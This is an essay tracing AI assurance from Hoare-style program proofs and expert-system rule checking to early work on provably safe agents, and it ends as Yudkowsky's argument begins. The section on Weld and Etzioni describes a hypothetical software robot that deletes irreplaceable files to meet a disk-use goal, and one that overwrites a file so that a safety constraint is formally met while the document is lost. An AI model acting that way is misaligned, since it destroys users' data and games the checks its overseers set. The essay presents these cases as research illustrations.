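# From proving AI correct to testing how it behaves: the changing basis of AI assurance

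## What it means to prove, to test and to assure

AI assurance is the work of giving good reasons to believe that an artificial intelligence system will behave acceptably in its intended use. *Assurance* also means the result of this work, confidence that the evidence justifies. Engineers assured bridges, aircraft and ordinary software long before anyone tried to assure AI, and most of the vocabulary comes from software engineering.

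What counts as a good reason to trust an AI system has changed. From the late 1960s, some computer scientists hoped to prove programs correct the way mathematicians prove theorems, and the hope carried over to AI systems whose rules people had written down. Most prominent AI systems today are neural networks, which learn their behaviour from data, and the people who vouch for them rely mainly on testing the finished system.

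### Specification, verification, validation

A *specification* is a precise statement of what a system must and must not do. Preece's *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering* gives the example of a program that plans how to load a vehicle. One requirement is that the program must never produce a load so unbalanced that it endangers the vehicle's operators. Another sets a standard of quality, for example that at least 90% of the loads come within 15% of the best possible. The quality standard is less exact than it looks, because for many practical problems nobody can say what the best possible solution is.

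*Verification* is checking a system against its specification. *Validation* is checking that the system meets the real need, including whether the specification was the right one. Boehm (1984), in *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications*, expressed verification as the question "am I building the product right?" and validation as "am I building the right product?", as reproduced in GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*. The software standard from IEEE (2004), the professional body for electrical engineers, likewise distinguishes conformity to requirements from fitness for the intended use.

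The loading program could pass verification and fail validation. Suppose every load balances and 92% of them come within the 15% margin, but the specification left out the order of deliveries, so drivers must empty half the vehicle at the first stop. The program meets its specification but not its users' needs. Preece notes that verification is largely objective, whereas validation requires some judgement because it compares a formal object with informal wishes.

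### Proving a program

Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, traces the idea of reasoning mathematically about programs to three works: one by Alan Turing in 1949, one by Robert Floyd in 1967 and one by Tony Hoare in 1969. Hoare's notation is the one that entered the textbooks. Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, wrote P{Q}R for the claim that if the assertion P is true before program Q starts, then R will be true when Q finishes. P is the *precondition* and R the *postcondition*. Later writers usually move the braces to the assertions and call the whole thing a Hoare triple:

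{x ≥ 0} y := x + 1 {y ≥ 1}

If x is at least 0 and the program then sets y to x + 1, y will be at least 1. The proof works backwards from the postcondition, y ≥ 1. Under Hoare's axiom of assignment, whatever is to be true of y afterwards must already be true of x + 1 beforehand, so replacing y with x + 1 in the postcondition gives the precondition x + 1 ≥ 1. Arithmetic shows that x ≥ 0 implies x + 1 ≥ 1, so the rule of consequence allows x ≥ 0 to be used as the precondition instead, which completes the proof. It covers every integer from 0 upwards without anyone having to run the program.

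Longer programs need two more rules. The first says that if one part of a program establishes the condition the next part requires, running both in order establishes the second part's result. The other covers loops and requires the prover to find an *invariant*, an assertion that each pass through the loop leaves true. Hoare's example divides a by b through repeated subtraction. The program sets a remainder r to a and a quotient q to 0. As long as b ≤ r, it subtracts b from r and adds 1 to q. The invariant is a = r + b × q. It holds at the start, because a = a + b × 0, and each pass moves one b from the remainder into the product without changing the sum. When the loop stops, r is smaller than b, so q and r are the quotient and remainder. Hoare's formal version takes twelve lines, and he called it excessively tedious.

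The theorem remains true if b is 0, even though the program then keeps subtracting 0 and never finishes. A Hoare triple of this kind describes only what holds if the program finishes. Hoare acknowledged this limit and left termination to a separate argument.

The program y := x + 1 shows another limit. The proof relied on a fact about mathematical integers, which have no maximum, but the largest signed integer a machine can store in 32 bits is 2,147,483,647. If x has that value, the precondition holds, but on a machine where overflow wraps around, the addition produces −2,147,483,648. The postcondition is then false, even though every step in the proof was correct.

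Hoare had foreseen this too, and distinguished three things that a machine might do on overflow. Under what he called the strict interpretation, the operation never completes, and the triple still holds because it covers only runs that finish. A machine with a firm boundary returns the largest number it can represent, so y is still at least 1. Only modulo arithmetic, in which the result wraps around, makes the triple false. Stating the assumption explicitly, for instance by tightening the precondition to 0 ≤ x < 2,147,483,647, makes the proof valid on all three machines. The looseness was partly deliberate. In *Retrospective*, Hoare (2009) recalled wanting axioms weak enough to suit widely varying hardware. As a result, a proof holds for a given machine only if the machine satisfies the axioms. In 1969 he described the ideal as a proof of the program, the compiler and the hardware, which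 would leave only the reliability of the electronics in doubt.

### Dijkstra on testing

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra turned to proof because of the limits of testing. *Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) uses the example of a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Testing it completely would mean trying all 2^54 pairs, which would take more than 10,000 years at some tens of microseconds each. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of those multiplications in its working life, but all of them had to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones it would perform. He concluded, in his best-known remark among programmers, that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their ..."

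The more components a program has, the less likely it is to be correct. If it has N components and each is correct with probability p, the chance that the whole program is correct is roughly p^N. With 1,000 components, each 99.9% likely to be correct, that chance is about 37%.

Dijkstra concluded that people should stop treating a mechanism as a black box, known only by its inputs and outputs. He argued that confidence has to come from its internal structure, so the programmer has a duty to give it a structure that people can reason about. In *The Humble Programmer* (1972), his Turing Award lecture, he warned against writing a program first and proving it later, which only adds to the programmer's burden. He wanted proof and program to "grow hand in hand", with the programmer deciding what a convincing proof would look like and then writing a program that fits it. Building a system together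 with the proof that it meets its specification is called *correctness by construction*. In a 1971 passage reprinted in *Correct by construction* (2018), Dijkstra even claimed that this takes less effort than programming alone. In *Formal Techniques and Sizeable Programs*, he reported that the method already worked for many small programs.

The remark about testing establishes that passing a set of tests cannot rule out an error elsewhere when the possible inputs vastly outnumber the tests and the tester knows nothing about how the program works inside. It is often taken to establish more. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, a commentary on the remark, points out that it does not apply when there are few enough inputs to try them all. The program y := x + 1 on 32-bit numbers has 4,294,967,296 possible inputs. A computer that checks a billion a second can try them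 all in a little over four seconds, and it finds the overflow that the proof over ideal integers missed. The remark also does not apply to claims weaker than certainty. A tester who draws inputs at random from those that users will supply can estimate how often the program fails, and the statistics for this come later.

Software is harder to judge from a few tests than most other machines. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, compares a computer system with a car on a test drive. An experienced driver can take a car out briefly and predict how it will handle a steep hill or bad weather. A car that behaved like software might drive well but explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

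### Two objections to proof

By the end of the 1970s program proving had influential advocates but, according to its critics, had not produced a single verified working system. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, predicted that it was "bound to fail". They began by arguing that, in practice, mathematicians believe a theorem because colleagues have listened to the proof, referees have read it, and others have restated it and used it without trouble, rather than because someone has written out a chain of formal deductions. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map, and it stood for eleven years until another mathematician, Percy Heawood, found the flaw without using formal logic.

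De Millo and colleagues argued that program verifications cannot go through this process because they are very long and shallow, so nobody wants to read them. They imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code to an automatic verifier and gets back 20,000 lines of proof with the message "VERIFIED". The programmer would have to take the message on faith. De Millo and colleagues also thought the message would never appear for a real program.

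They also made an argument about specifications that does not depend on whether anyone reads proofs. What people want from a program starts out informal, while the program is formal, and no formal proof covers the step from one to the other. Real requirements are also long, odd and always changing. They reported that the French national railway's payroll needed more than 3,000 pay rates. Some useful code had no specification that anyone could write. The Reverse Cuthill-McKee algorithm outperformed its predecessor in laboratory tests and in production for years before anyone could show why, and programmers sensibly went on using it.

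The philosopher James Fetzer took a different approach in 1988. In *Program verification* he argued that the notion rests on an ambiguity. An algorithm is a logical structure that one can prove things about, but a program is a *causal model* of the algorithm that a physical machine executes, and no deduction can guarantee how a physical thing will behave. He concluded that a completely reliable proof of a program's performance is impossible even in theory. The overflow at 2,147,483,647 is a minor example, though it is predictable and one can write it into the axioms. A memory chip that fails in the heat is a clearer example.

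Paulson, who works on verification, thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who claims that proof makes testing unnecessary. Physicists prove theorems about models of planets, and the theorems are useful because the models are good. Paulson seems right, and the early advocates of verification had already conceded much of the point. Hoare made his conclusions conditional on the compiler and the hardware, and Dijkstra advised programmers to list the machine properties a proof relies on. Fetzer's objection applies more to the way people advertise verification. Paulson gives more credit to Avra Cohn, who a year after Fetzer criticised exaggerated claims about how much of a system had been verified.

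### What verified systems show

The prediction that the message would never read "VERIFIED" was wrong. The usual examples are seL4, an operating-system kernel (the innermost program, which controls access to the machine), and CompCert, a compiler for the C programming language. Software checked each step of their proofs, so people need to read only the specification and the list of assumptions. This largely addresses the 1979 complaint that no human would read the proofs. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, accept that proof is a social activity and see no conflict between that and formal checking. Leslie Lamport, who had replied to the 1979 paper in a *Letter to the Editor*, later wrote that it contrasted a sensible engineering attitude with a view of verification that only naive advocates held, though he admitted there were a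 good many of them.

The assumptions deserve as much attention as the proofs. Paulson asked Gerwin Klein, one of the people behind seL4, what remained to test in a kernel whose functions the team had fully verified. The team still tested code that the proof assumes to be correct, configurations of the kernel that the proof does not cover, speed and timing, and how the kernel works with other software. They even tested verified code, to confirm that its interface was what they had intended. Researchers who looked for errors in C compilers found some in CompCert, in the parts without a proof. Paulson concludes that bugs do not seem to turn up in verified code.

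That record is strong evidence for verification in Boehm's sense, but it supports the critics on validation. A team that tests proved code to see whether it does what they meant is checking by experiment the informal step that De Millo and colleagues (1979) said no proof could cover. *On Proofs, Programs, and Houses* (Recto, 2020) also finds the 1979 paper far too pessimistic about whether verification was workable, but largely right that success with toy programs does not simply scale up to real ones.

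De Millo and Lipton still hold their view, and they defended the paper at an online event in June 2021. Computational Complexity's *I went to the "debate" about Program Verif and the Lipton-Demillo-Perlis paper* (2021), an approving account by someone in the audience, notes that it was hardly a debate, since both speakers and the moderator agreed. Interest in proof has since risen again. AI systems now write code faster than people can understand it, and Aktagon's *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (2026) names this as one of the reasons.

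### When nobody wrote the rules

Code that an AI system writes is still an ordinary program that people can read and whose purpose they can try to state. The AI system itself is usually a *trained model*, whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted on data. Conventional programs, including the rule-based AI of the 1970s and 1980s, follow instructions that people wrote.

Suppose a developer trains a model to add one to a number instead of writing the program y := x + 1. The developer chooses a general form, y = w × x + b, and leaves open the numbers w and b, which are called *parameters*. The developer also collects *training data*, examples with the right answers: 0 goes with 1, 1 with 2, and 2 with 3. A training procedure starts from arbitrary values of w and b, compares the model's answers with the right ones, and repeatedly changes the parameters a little to reduce the difference. If it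 stops at w = 0.999 and b = 1.001, the model answers 1.001, 2.000 and 2.999 for the three examples. Its *training error*, the average difference between its answers and the right ones on the training data, is then below one thousandth.

Users care about the error on new data. Given 3, the model answers 3.998, close to the correct answer of 4. Given 1,000,000, it answers about 999,001, which is wrong by 1,000. The training error did not reveal this because all the training examples were small numbers. Some theorems limit a model's error on new data, but they generally assume that the new examples come from the same source as the old ones, and here they do not.

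The Hoare triple still holds, because in exact arithmetic 0.999 × x + 1.001 is at least 1 for any x of at least 0. The proof is as short as before. We can still prove things about a trained model because its parameters are ordinary numbers and running it is ordinary arithmetic. But the developer could prove the triple and still release a program that adds incorrectly, since "at least 1" is only part of the requirement. In this case we can write down the full requirement, y = x + 1, and the model fails it.

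People mostly train models for tasks where they cannot write a formal specification. No one has a formula for which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, or which replies to a worried patient are honest and helpful. Anyone who had one would be well on the way to writing the program by hand. The training examples stand in for the missing specification, and they cover only the cases that someone thought to collect.

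Dijkstra's alternative, looking inside the box, is also difficult. The adding model has two parameters, and we can see what each does. A large language model has billions, and no programmer chose any of them for a reason that a reader could recover and check. Reverse Cuthill-McKee was unusual among written programs because it was useful for years before anyone knew why it worked, but this is normal for trained models. This leaves open what can replace a proof when nobody wrote the rules and nobody can write the full specification.

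## Checking rule-based expert systems

Expert systems, which businesses used widely in the 1980s, were easier to inspect than trained models because people wrote every rule. They were often no easier to specify, because their developers usually could not say exactly what the finished system had to achieve.

An *expert system* is a program that does a job normally left to a specialist, such as diagnosing a fault in a machine. It usually has two parts. The *knowledge base* contains if-then rules that developers have drawn out of specialists. The *inference engine* is a general program that applies the rules. It starts from the facts of a case, finds a rule whose conditions they meet, adds that rule's conclusion to the facts and looks for the next rule. A very small knowledge base for loading parcels into a van might contain five rules:

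1. If a parcel contains glass, it is fragile.
2. If a parcel contains electronics, it is fragile.
3. If a parcel is fragile, it goes on top.
4. If a parcel contains glass, it goes on top.
5. If a parcel is heavy, it goes at the bottom.

For a parcel with a laptop in it, the engine applies rule 2 to conclude that the parcel is fragile, and then rule 3 to put it on top.

Morell (1989), in *Use of Metaknowledge in the Verification of Knowledge-Based Systems*, lists easier verification among the advantages often claimed for this design. Developers could buy a ready-made engine and concentrate on the rules. Because all the rules have the same form, another program can read and analyse them. The design also resembles formal logic, with the knowledge base as the axioms and the engine as the rules of inference. O'Keefe and O'Leary (1993), in *Expert system verification and validation*, accept the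 claim for small systems but add that large ones have the same difficulties as any large program.

Gilstrap notes in *Validation and Verification of Expert Systems*, a paper on the development method at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, that teams often built expert systems as a series of prototypes without written requirements. This left them nothing to verify the systems against, and teams seldom tried.

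### MYCIN and the physicians

Early developers of expert systems mostly checked them by running test cases and judging the answers. The best-known example is MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised physicians on antibiotics. Its developers first tried it on patients with bacteria in the blood. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979) describes those results as encouraging but hard to interpret, because the study was not blinded and specialists disagreed about the best treatment for each case.

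The next study addressed both difficulties. *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared MYCIN's choice of drugs with the choices of nine human prescribers in ten cases of meningitis. Eight independent meningitis specialists judged the prescriptions without knowing which came from the computer. According to O'Keefe and O'Leary, each evaluator could rate a prescription as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. The middle rating allowed for honest disagreement between specialists. With ten prescribers, ten cases and eight evaluators, the design yields 800 judgements, 80 of them on MYCIN.

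Specialists rated MYCIN's advice acceptable in 52 of 80 judgements, or 65%. O'Keefe and O'Leary consider its performance reasonably close to that of the experts at Stanford, which implies that the evaluators also rejected a good share of the human prescriptions. The rating measures how far specialists agreed with the advice, not whether patients would have recovered.

Ten is also a small number of cases, and developers of other expert systems had even more trouble deciding what to count as a right answer. They usually ran the system on cases that a specialist had already solved and scored it by how often it gave the same answer, but the specialist may be wrong. One of the two survey writers worked on a system for selecting personnel, and its testers found several cases in which the system had decided correctly and the earlier expert had missed or misread something. Comparing predictions with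 outcomes can also mislead, because a prediction can affect the outcome. If a bank's expert predicts that a company will do badly and the bank withdraws its support, the prediction may have contributed to the company's later troubles.

Even when testers have reliable answers to check a system against, the percentage it gets right depends on which cases they choose. In any year between 95% and 98% of American firms do not go bankrupt, so a system could classify 95% of firms correctly without finding any bankruptcies. Gilstrap thought it unreasonable to demand that an expert system pass every test, since human experts do not succeed every time. That is sensible, but it leaves open which failures to accept. O'Keefe and O'Leary recommend weighing the consequences of rejecting a sound system against those of accepting an unsound one. For medical systems they want the risk of accepting an unsound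 one to be close to zero, and they admit this is very hard to show.

### Comparing the rules with one another

Another approach looks for signs of error in the rules themselves, without requiring the right answers to be known. In 1982 Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe at Stanford published a program that checked the rules of ONCOCIN, an expert system that advised doctors on chemotherapy. The program needed no test cases, specification or inference engine, and it could work on an unfinished knowledge base. It grouped the rules that reach a conclusion about the same item in the same context, laid them out as a table of conditions, and looked for rules that conflicted or repeated each other and for combinations of conditions that no rule covered. It found several such problems in ONCOCIN.

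Later programs looked for the same kinds of problem under varying names. Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992), in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, defined these problems exactly in logic and called them *anomalies*. They defined four kinds, and the parcel rules contain three of them.

*Redundancy* means that a rule follows from the others. Rule 4 is redundant because rules 1 and 3 already put glass on top. The term also covers rules that can never apply, because their conditions cannot all be true at once, and rules whose conclusions are never used. An unused conclusion often results from a typing error. For example, if rule 2 concluded "fragil" instead of "fragile", no other rule would use it.

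*Ambivalence*, which most of the tools call conflict, means that some possible input leads to conclusions that cannot both be true. For example, rule 4 puts a heavy glass aquarium on top and rule 5 puts it at the bottom. The program can detect this only if someone has declared that a parcel cannot be in both places.

*Deficiency* means that some possible input leads to no conclusion. A light box of towels contains neither glass nor electronics, so none of the five rules assigns it a place.

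*Circularity* means that the rules can lead back to where they started. The parcel rules do not have this problem, but they would if the developer added a sixth rule:

6. If a parcel goes on top, it is fragile.

Rules 3 and 6 now lead to each other, and a naive engine could go round them for ever.

The ONCOCIN checker compared rules only two at a time, so it would miss the redundancy of rule 4, which shows only when rules 1 and 3 are joined. Its successors gradually extended the search. Lockheed's CHECK (1985) also compared pairs but added a test for loops. KB-Reducer, which Allen Ginsberg developed at AT&T Bell Laboratories in 1987, followed whole chains of rules, as did Lockheed's later and more ambitious project EVA, the Expert Systems Validation Associate. COVER, from Concordia University in Montreal, joined the pair checks to the chain checks and added a practical search for missing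 rules. The comparison by Preece and colleagues comes to this:

| Tool | Redundancy | Conflict | Circularity | Deficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONCOCIN's rule checker | pairs of rules | pairs of rules | no | combinations that no rule in a group covers |
| CHECK | pairs of rules | pairs with identical conditions | yes | values that no rule mentions |
| KB-Reducer | whole chains | whole chains | yes | no |
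| EVA | whole chains | whole chains | yes | values that no rule mentions |
| COVER | whole chains | whole chains | yes | plausible missing cases |

### How KB-Reducer labels conclusions

For every conclusion, KB-Reducer computes a *label*, which lists the smallest sets of input facts that lead to it. The method cannot handle loops, so the developer must first remove rule 6. KB-Reducer then sorts the remaining rules into levels. Rules 1, 2, 4 and 5 depend only on facts the user enters, so they are at level 0. Rule 3 depends on "fragile", which is a conclusion of level 0 rules, so it is at level 1.

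It processes level 0 first. Rule 1 puts {glass} into the label of "fragile" and rule 2 puts in {electronics}. Rule 4 puts {glass} into the label of "on top", and rule 5 puts {heavy} into the label of "at the bottom". At level 1, rule 3 passes the whole label of "fragile" on to "on top". The finished labels are:

- fragile: {glass} or {electronics}
- on top: {glass} or {electronics}
- at the bottom: {heavy}

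KB-Reducer reports a rule as redundant if other rules supply everything it contributes to the labels. Rule 3 is the only source of {electronics} in the label of "on top", so it is needed. Rule 4 contributes only {glass}, which rule 3 also supplies, so KB-Reducer reports rule 4 as redundant. EVA reached the same result by removing a rule, assuming its conditions were true, and trying to prove its conclusion from the remaining rules. Without rule 4, a parcel containing glass is still fragile by rule 1 and still goes on top by rule 3.

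To find conflicts, KB-Reducer compares the labels of conclusions that cannot both hold. If one label contained {glass} and the other {glass, heavy}, it would report a contradiction, because any parcel that met the larger set would lead to both conclusions. Here neither {glass} nor {heavy} contains the other, so it reports a potential contradiction for parcels that meet both conditions. It does the same for heavy parcels with electronics. A developer who knows that such parcels never arrive can declare the combination impossible, which removes the warning.

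Each input fact may be true, false or irrelevant, so n facts allow up to 3^n sets, which is about 850 billion for 25 facts. Ginsberg argued that a knowledge base reaches this limit only if somebody has written rules that distinguish all those cases, and that nobody writes that many. Experience seems to support him. *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, Preece's survey of work in North America, reports that Boeing ran a later version of the tool on seven of its own systems, found a variety of faults and never met the worst case. The tool was still slow. It took ten hours of computing to check one knowledge base, which had 570 rules according to Preece and 370 according to O'Keefe and O'Leary.

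Missing rules are harder to find, because the obvious method is to try every combination of inputs. One knowledge base that Preece and colleagues describe had 144 rules and 49 items of data, each with three possible values, which makes 3^49 or about 2.4 × 10^23 combinations. COVER generated only about 11,000. It tried small combinations first, so that it could skip larger ones containing a gap it had already found. It also combined only items that existing rules already connected, so it may miss a gap that involves two items no rule connects.

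EVA had the widest aims. In *Building Validation Tools For Knowledge-Based Systems*, Stachowitz, Chang and colleagues wanted it to work with any brand of expert-system software and to address whether both the program and the expert's knowledge were correct. Much of the design was still a plan at that point. Lockheed later stopped the work, and Preece reports that nobody inside or outside the company was using EVA.

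### Anomalies that are not faults

An anomaly is not always an error, and Preece and colleagues give several cases in which a developer might create one on purpose. Rule 4 could be a shortcut that saves the engine a step. Two rules that lead to each other do no harm if the engine detects loops and the user can enter either fact directly. Developers also often paired a specific rule with a general fallback and relied on the engine to try the specific one first. O'Keefe and O'Leary add that, in systems that attach a degree of certainty to each conclusion, the specific rule may correctly reach the same conclusion with more certainty.

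A rule may look redundant because its author left out a condition, and deleting it would then make the system worse. A person therefore has to review each report and decide what to do.

This became harder as developers moved to languages such as OPS5, in which a rule does something when it applies instead of just stating what follows. Suppose a loading program has these two rules:

- If a parcel is waiting and heavy, put it at the bottom and delete "waiting".
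- If a parcel is waiting, put it on top and delete "waiting".

Read as logical statements, the rules put every heavy parcel both on top and at the bottom, so a checker reports a conflict. An engine that prefers the more specific rule avoids this conflict. It puts the heavy parcel at the bottom and deletes "waiting", so the general rule no longer applies. An engine that picks the general rule first wrongly puts the heavy parcel on top. A checker that ignores the order of events reports the same conflict for both engines. Preece concluded that the logical reading of such rules was too approximate for anomaly detection to work very well.

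Several groups tried to verify these programs as sequences of steps instead, and Honeywell adapted Dijkstra's methods to do this. Most attempts dealt only with toy problems, such as noughts and crosses or packing a supermarket bag, and even those took a great deal of effort. According to Preece, only IBM's reached industrial scale. The approach also needed a formal specification of what the program should do, which researchers had serious difficulty obtaining. Anomaly checkers did not need one, because a contradiction is suspect whatever the program is for.

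### Five studies of what the checks found

In 2001 Preece looked for evidence on how well these methods worked and found five studies. Most used *seeded faults*, which researchers plant in a system to see how many each method catches.

At the University of Minnesota, Kirani, Zualkernan and Tsai planted faults in a system of 41 rules about chip manufacturing. They imitated mistakes from three phases of development, and then compared a simple anomaly checker with two ways of choosing test cases by hand. Structure-based testing aims to exercise every part of the rule base, whereas function-based testing works from what the system is supposed to do. The methods found these shares of the planted faults:

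| Method | Specification faults | Design faults | Implementation faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly checking | 38% | 27% | 19% |
| Structure-based testing | 54% | 68% | 74% |
| Function-based testing | 75% | 92% | 62% |

Testing did best in every column, but the comparison favoured it. The system was so small that testers could try every input, which is rarely possible in industry, and the checker could compare only pairs of rules. Preece concluded that the study gave no clear evidence for or against the better tools.

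At SRI, a research institute in California, Rushby and Crow also compared a simple checker with manual testing, on a real aerospace system of 100 rules. The faults they found were real rather than planted, so nobody knew the total number. The Concordia group ran COVER on four working systems, from NASA and Lockheed, an adhesive-tape manufacturer, the British health service and Bell Canada, and found real and potentially serious faults in each. In the health service's planning system, which had 405 rules and similar objects, COVER reported 66 anomalies, 40 of them conflicts. The group did not compare COVER with any other method, so the study does not show what testing would have caught.

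SAIC, an American contractor, ran a controlled experiment on two systems from the nuclear power industry. Groups of developers and of specialists in the field looked for planted faults, some by reading the rules and others with an anomaly checker. The groups with a tool found almost twice as many faults in 18% less time, with half as many false alarms. Those using VERITE, an improved version of COVER, found 59% of the faults, while those using a simulated, more advanced tool found 69%. This is good evidence that a checker works better than unaided reading, which Preece describes as the most common method and arguably the least reliable. It does not show whether a checker works better than testing.

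The study at the University of Savoie is the most useful on how methods combine. Preece, Talbot and Vignollet took a real system of 207 rules for diagnosing aerospace faults and made three versions of it, each with different planted faults. In every version, SACCO, which checked for redundancy and conflict, found at least 35% of the planted faults. COCTO, which looked for missing knowledge, and SYCOJET, which generated test cases, each found at least 27%. SYCOJET's tests exercised at most 46% of the rules, a limit the researchers set to save computing time. Together the three tools found at least 61% of the faults in every version, and fewer than 29% of the detected faults were found by more than one tool. Dropping any one tool would probably have left more faults undetected, and even all three together could miss up to 39%. Preece thought this was the best evidence for combining methods,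 but said that three versions of one system were too few for statistical confidence.

He concluded that the field knew very little about how well the methods worked. The studies used different kinds of system, different tools and slightly different kinds of fault, so their results could hardly be combined. None of the studies had tested formal proof. He could say only that the methods seemed to complement one another and that none was worthless. He proposed a much larger study, with fault types drawn from real projects, and noted that such data were scarce partly because developers did not like to advertise their failures.

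### Consistent rules and true rules

John Rushby of SRI criticised EVA in the late 1980s as ad hoc, because its developers had not fully defined in logic the properties it looked for. He also wanted developers to separate the requirements they could state exactly from those they could not. As Preece reports his view, input formats and processing speed are no harder to specify for an expert system than for ordinary software, but competence is. Rushby divided competence into a minimum and a desired level. For the vehicle-loading program, the ban on dangerous loads belongs to the minimum and the 15% target to the desired level. Developers could hope to specify the minimum precisely and check it rigorously, which would give good assurance against disaster even if nobody could define the system's general quality. To assess the desired level, he suggested comparing the system with a detailed simulation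 of the problem or, if there was none, with human experts.

Preece agreed that formal methods were desirable, and essential in safety-critical systems. But he thought it unrealistic to rely on them alone for an expert system, because developers could rarely make sure that a formal specification captured everything the users needed. He held that proof, where possible, had to be combined with test cases and trials in the place where people would use the system. Gilstrap likewise held that verification and validation find different kinds of error and that neither is enough alone. These views conflict with Rushby's less than it may appear, since he also relied on comparison with experts for the part of the job that nobody could specify.

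The anomaly checkers could not fill that gap because they work only on the form of the rules. Morell gives the example of a knowledge base about football players that records both that Joe is male and that Joe is pregnant. A checker with the right declaration can flag the pair, but it cannot determine which entry is false, because that depends on whether "Joe" stands for Joe Montana or for a woman named Josephine. Someone with a complete description of the world that the rules are about could check them against it, but Morell points out that the description could then serve as the knowledge base.

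Expert systems contained specialists' rules but not the reasons behind them. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* describes these as rules of thumb that only deeper models of disease can justify. A medical rule could be consistent with every other rule in the system and still reflect a mistaken view of the illness.

The parcel rules show how little KB-Reducer's labels depend on whether the rules are correct. Suppose the person who wrote them had confused the two positions, putting fragile parcels at the bottom and heavy ones on top. KB-Reducer would compute the same labels with the two names exchanged, report rule 4 as redundant and warn about heavy parcels containing glass or electronics. The developer could delete rule 4, decide where those heavy parcels go, add a rule for towels and get a clean report, but the program would still stack heavy boxes on laptops. Someone with experience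 of loading vans would notice the mistake in the first few test cases.

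## Plans to prove that AI agents are safe

Expert systems mostly gave advice, and a person decided whether to follow it. An *agent* chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out itself, so a bad choice can do damage before anyone reviews it. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov had imagined a First Law of Robotics, under which a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. In the 1990s a few researchers began to ask whether they could prove that a program obeys something like that law.

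### Constraints on a planner

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) deals with *planners*, programs that search for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. In one example, a user tells a software robot to bring disk use below 90%, and the robot does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody had copied to tape. The user never mentioned the documents, and no user could list everything to protect with every order, so Weld and Etzioni gave the planner constraints that apply to all orders.

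The stronger kind is dont-disturb(C), which forbids any action that makes C false where C was true at the start. For the disk robot, C applies to every file f:

written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file)

The symbol ∨ means "or", so the formula is true if a tape copy of f exists or f is still on the disk. The planner has a description of everything each action changes, so it can work out that deleting paper.tex breaks the constraint if there is no tape copy. It then has four options. It can *disavow* the threat if the effect was already true at the start, for instance because the file was already gone. If the action does harm only under some condition, the planner can *confront* the threat by making sure the condition is false. It can *evade* the threat by making the other half of the constraint true, which here means copying the file to tape. Otherwise it must *refuse* the action and look for another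 way to reach the goal. If it finds none, the robot disobeys the order.

A weaker constraint, restore(C), lets the agent disturb something as long as it puts it back by the end, for example by compressing a file again after reading it. A direct order overrides restore but not dont-disturb. Both constraints use the state of the world when the order arrives as their reference point, so the agent need not repair what was already wrong. This also means that an agent that does nothing satisfies every dont-disturb constraint, so no set of them can contradict itself.

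The guarantee holds only if the agent knows the initial state completely and correctly, nothing else changes the world, and every action has exactly the predicted effect. Weld and Etzioni considered weakening the first two assumptions the most important open problem. They also left the second half of the First Law, the duty to prevent harm, mostly unsolved, because an agent with that duty might spend all its time looking for danger instead of working. And they asked whether constraints like theirs were the right way to represent harm. The disk robot gives reason for doubt, because if it overwrites paper.tex with a blank page, a file of that name still exists and the plan satisfies the constraint, even though the document is lost.

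### Checking again after learning

Weld and Etzioni's planner did not learn. In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, first published in 2000, Diana Gordon of the US Naval Research Laboratory asked how a guarantee could still hold after an agent changes its own plan (Gordon, 2011). She thought the First Law was too general to implement and wanted specific properties such as "Never delete a user's file".

Gordon represents each agent's plan as a *finite-state automaton*, which has a fixed set of states, the actions allowed in each state, and conditions for moving between them. A *model checker* searches every state the plan can reach and either confirms a property or produces a counterexample. In her example, a far rover collects samples on another planet, a second rover carries them to a lander, and the lander transmits data to Earth. One property is that the second rover never delivers while the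 lander is transmitting. Gordon calls a ban of this kind an *invariance* property. Another, a *response* property, is that whenever the far rover delivers, the lander eventually receives. The model checker confirmed both for the original plans.

If the lander's transmitter breaks, the lander may learn to drop the action "transmit". Nobody needs to check the plans again, because the new plans allow only some of the old behaviours, and any property that held for all the old behaviours also holds for those that remain. The learner must still make sure that some behaviour remains, since a plan that permits nothing satisfies every property.

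Adding an option to an agent's plan can break any property. Some changes redirect the agent between states it could already reach. In a single shared plan, these changes preserve invariance because they make no new action possible, but they can break a response property by letting the agent loop forever without responding. When each agent has its own plan, only removing options is safe without a new check.

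For the other changes, Gordon wrote algorithms that recheck only what the change affects. She tested them on three agents with up to 45 states each, or 91,125 joint states. After an option was added, checking a response property from scratch took 2,870 seconds on average (about 48 minutes), while her fastest test took about six millionths of a second. That test never passes a change that breaks the property, but half its verdicts at that size were false alarms. Gordon argued that the speed largely made up for the false alarms, because an agent could try many changes in sequence until one passed. The plans in these experiments were randomly generated, and the method did not cover chance events or deadlines.

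### Yudkowsky's argument for proof

Gordon's agents altered small parts of a plan, but Eliezer Yudkowsky worried about an AI that repeatedly rewrites its own program and becomes more capable as it does so. He worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Yudkowsky (2006) set out his argument in the draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a book chapter published in 2008.

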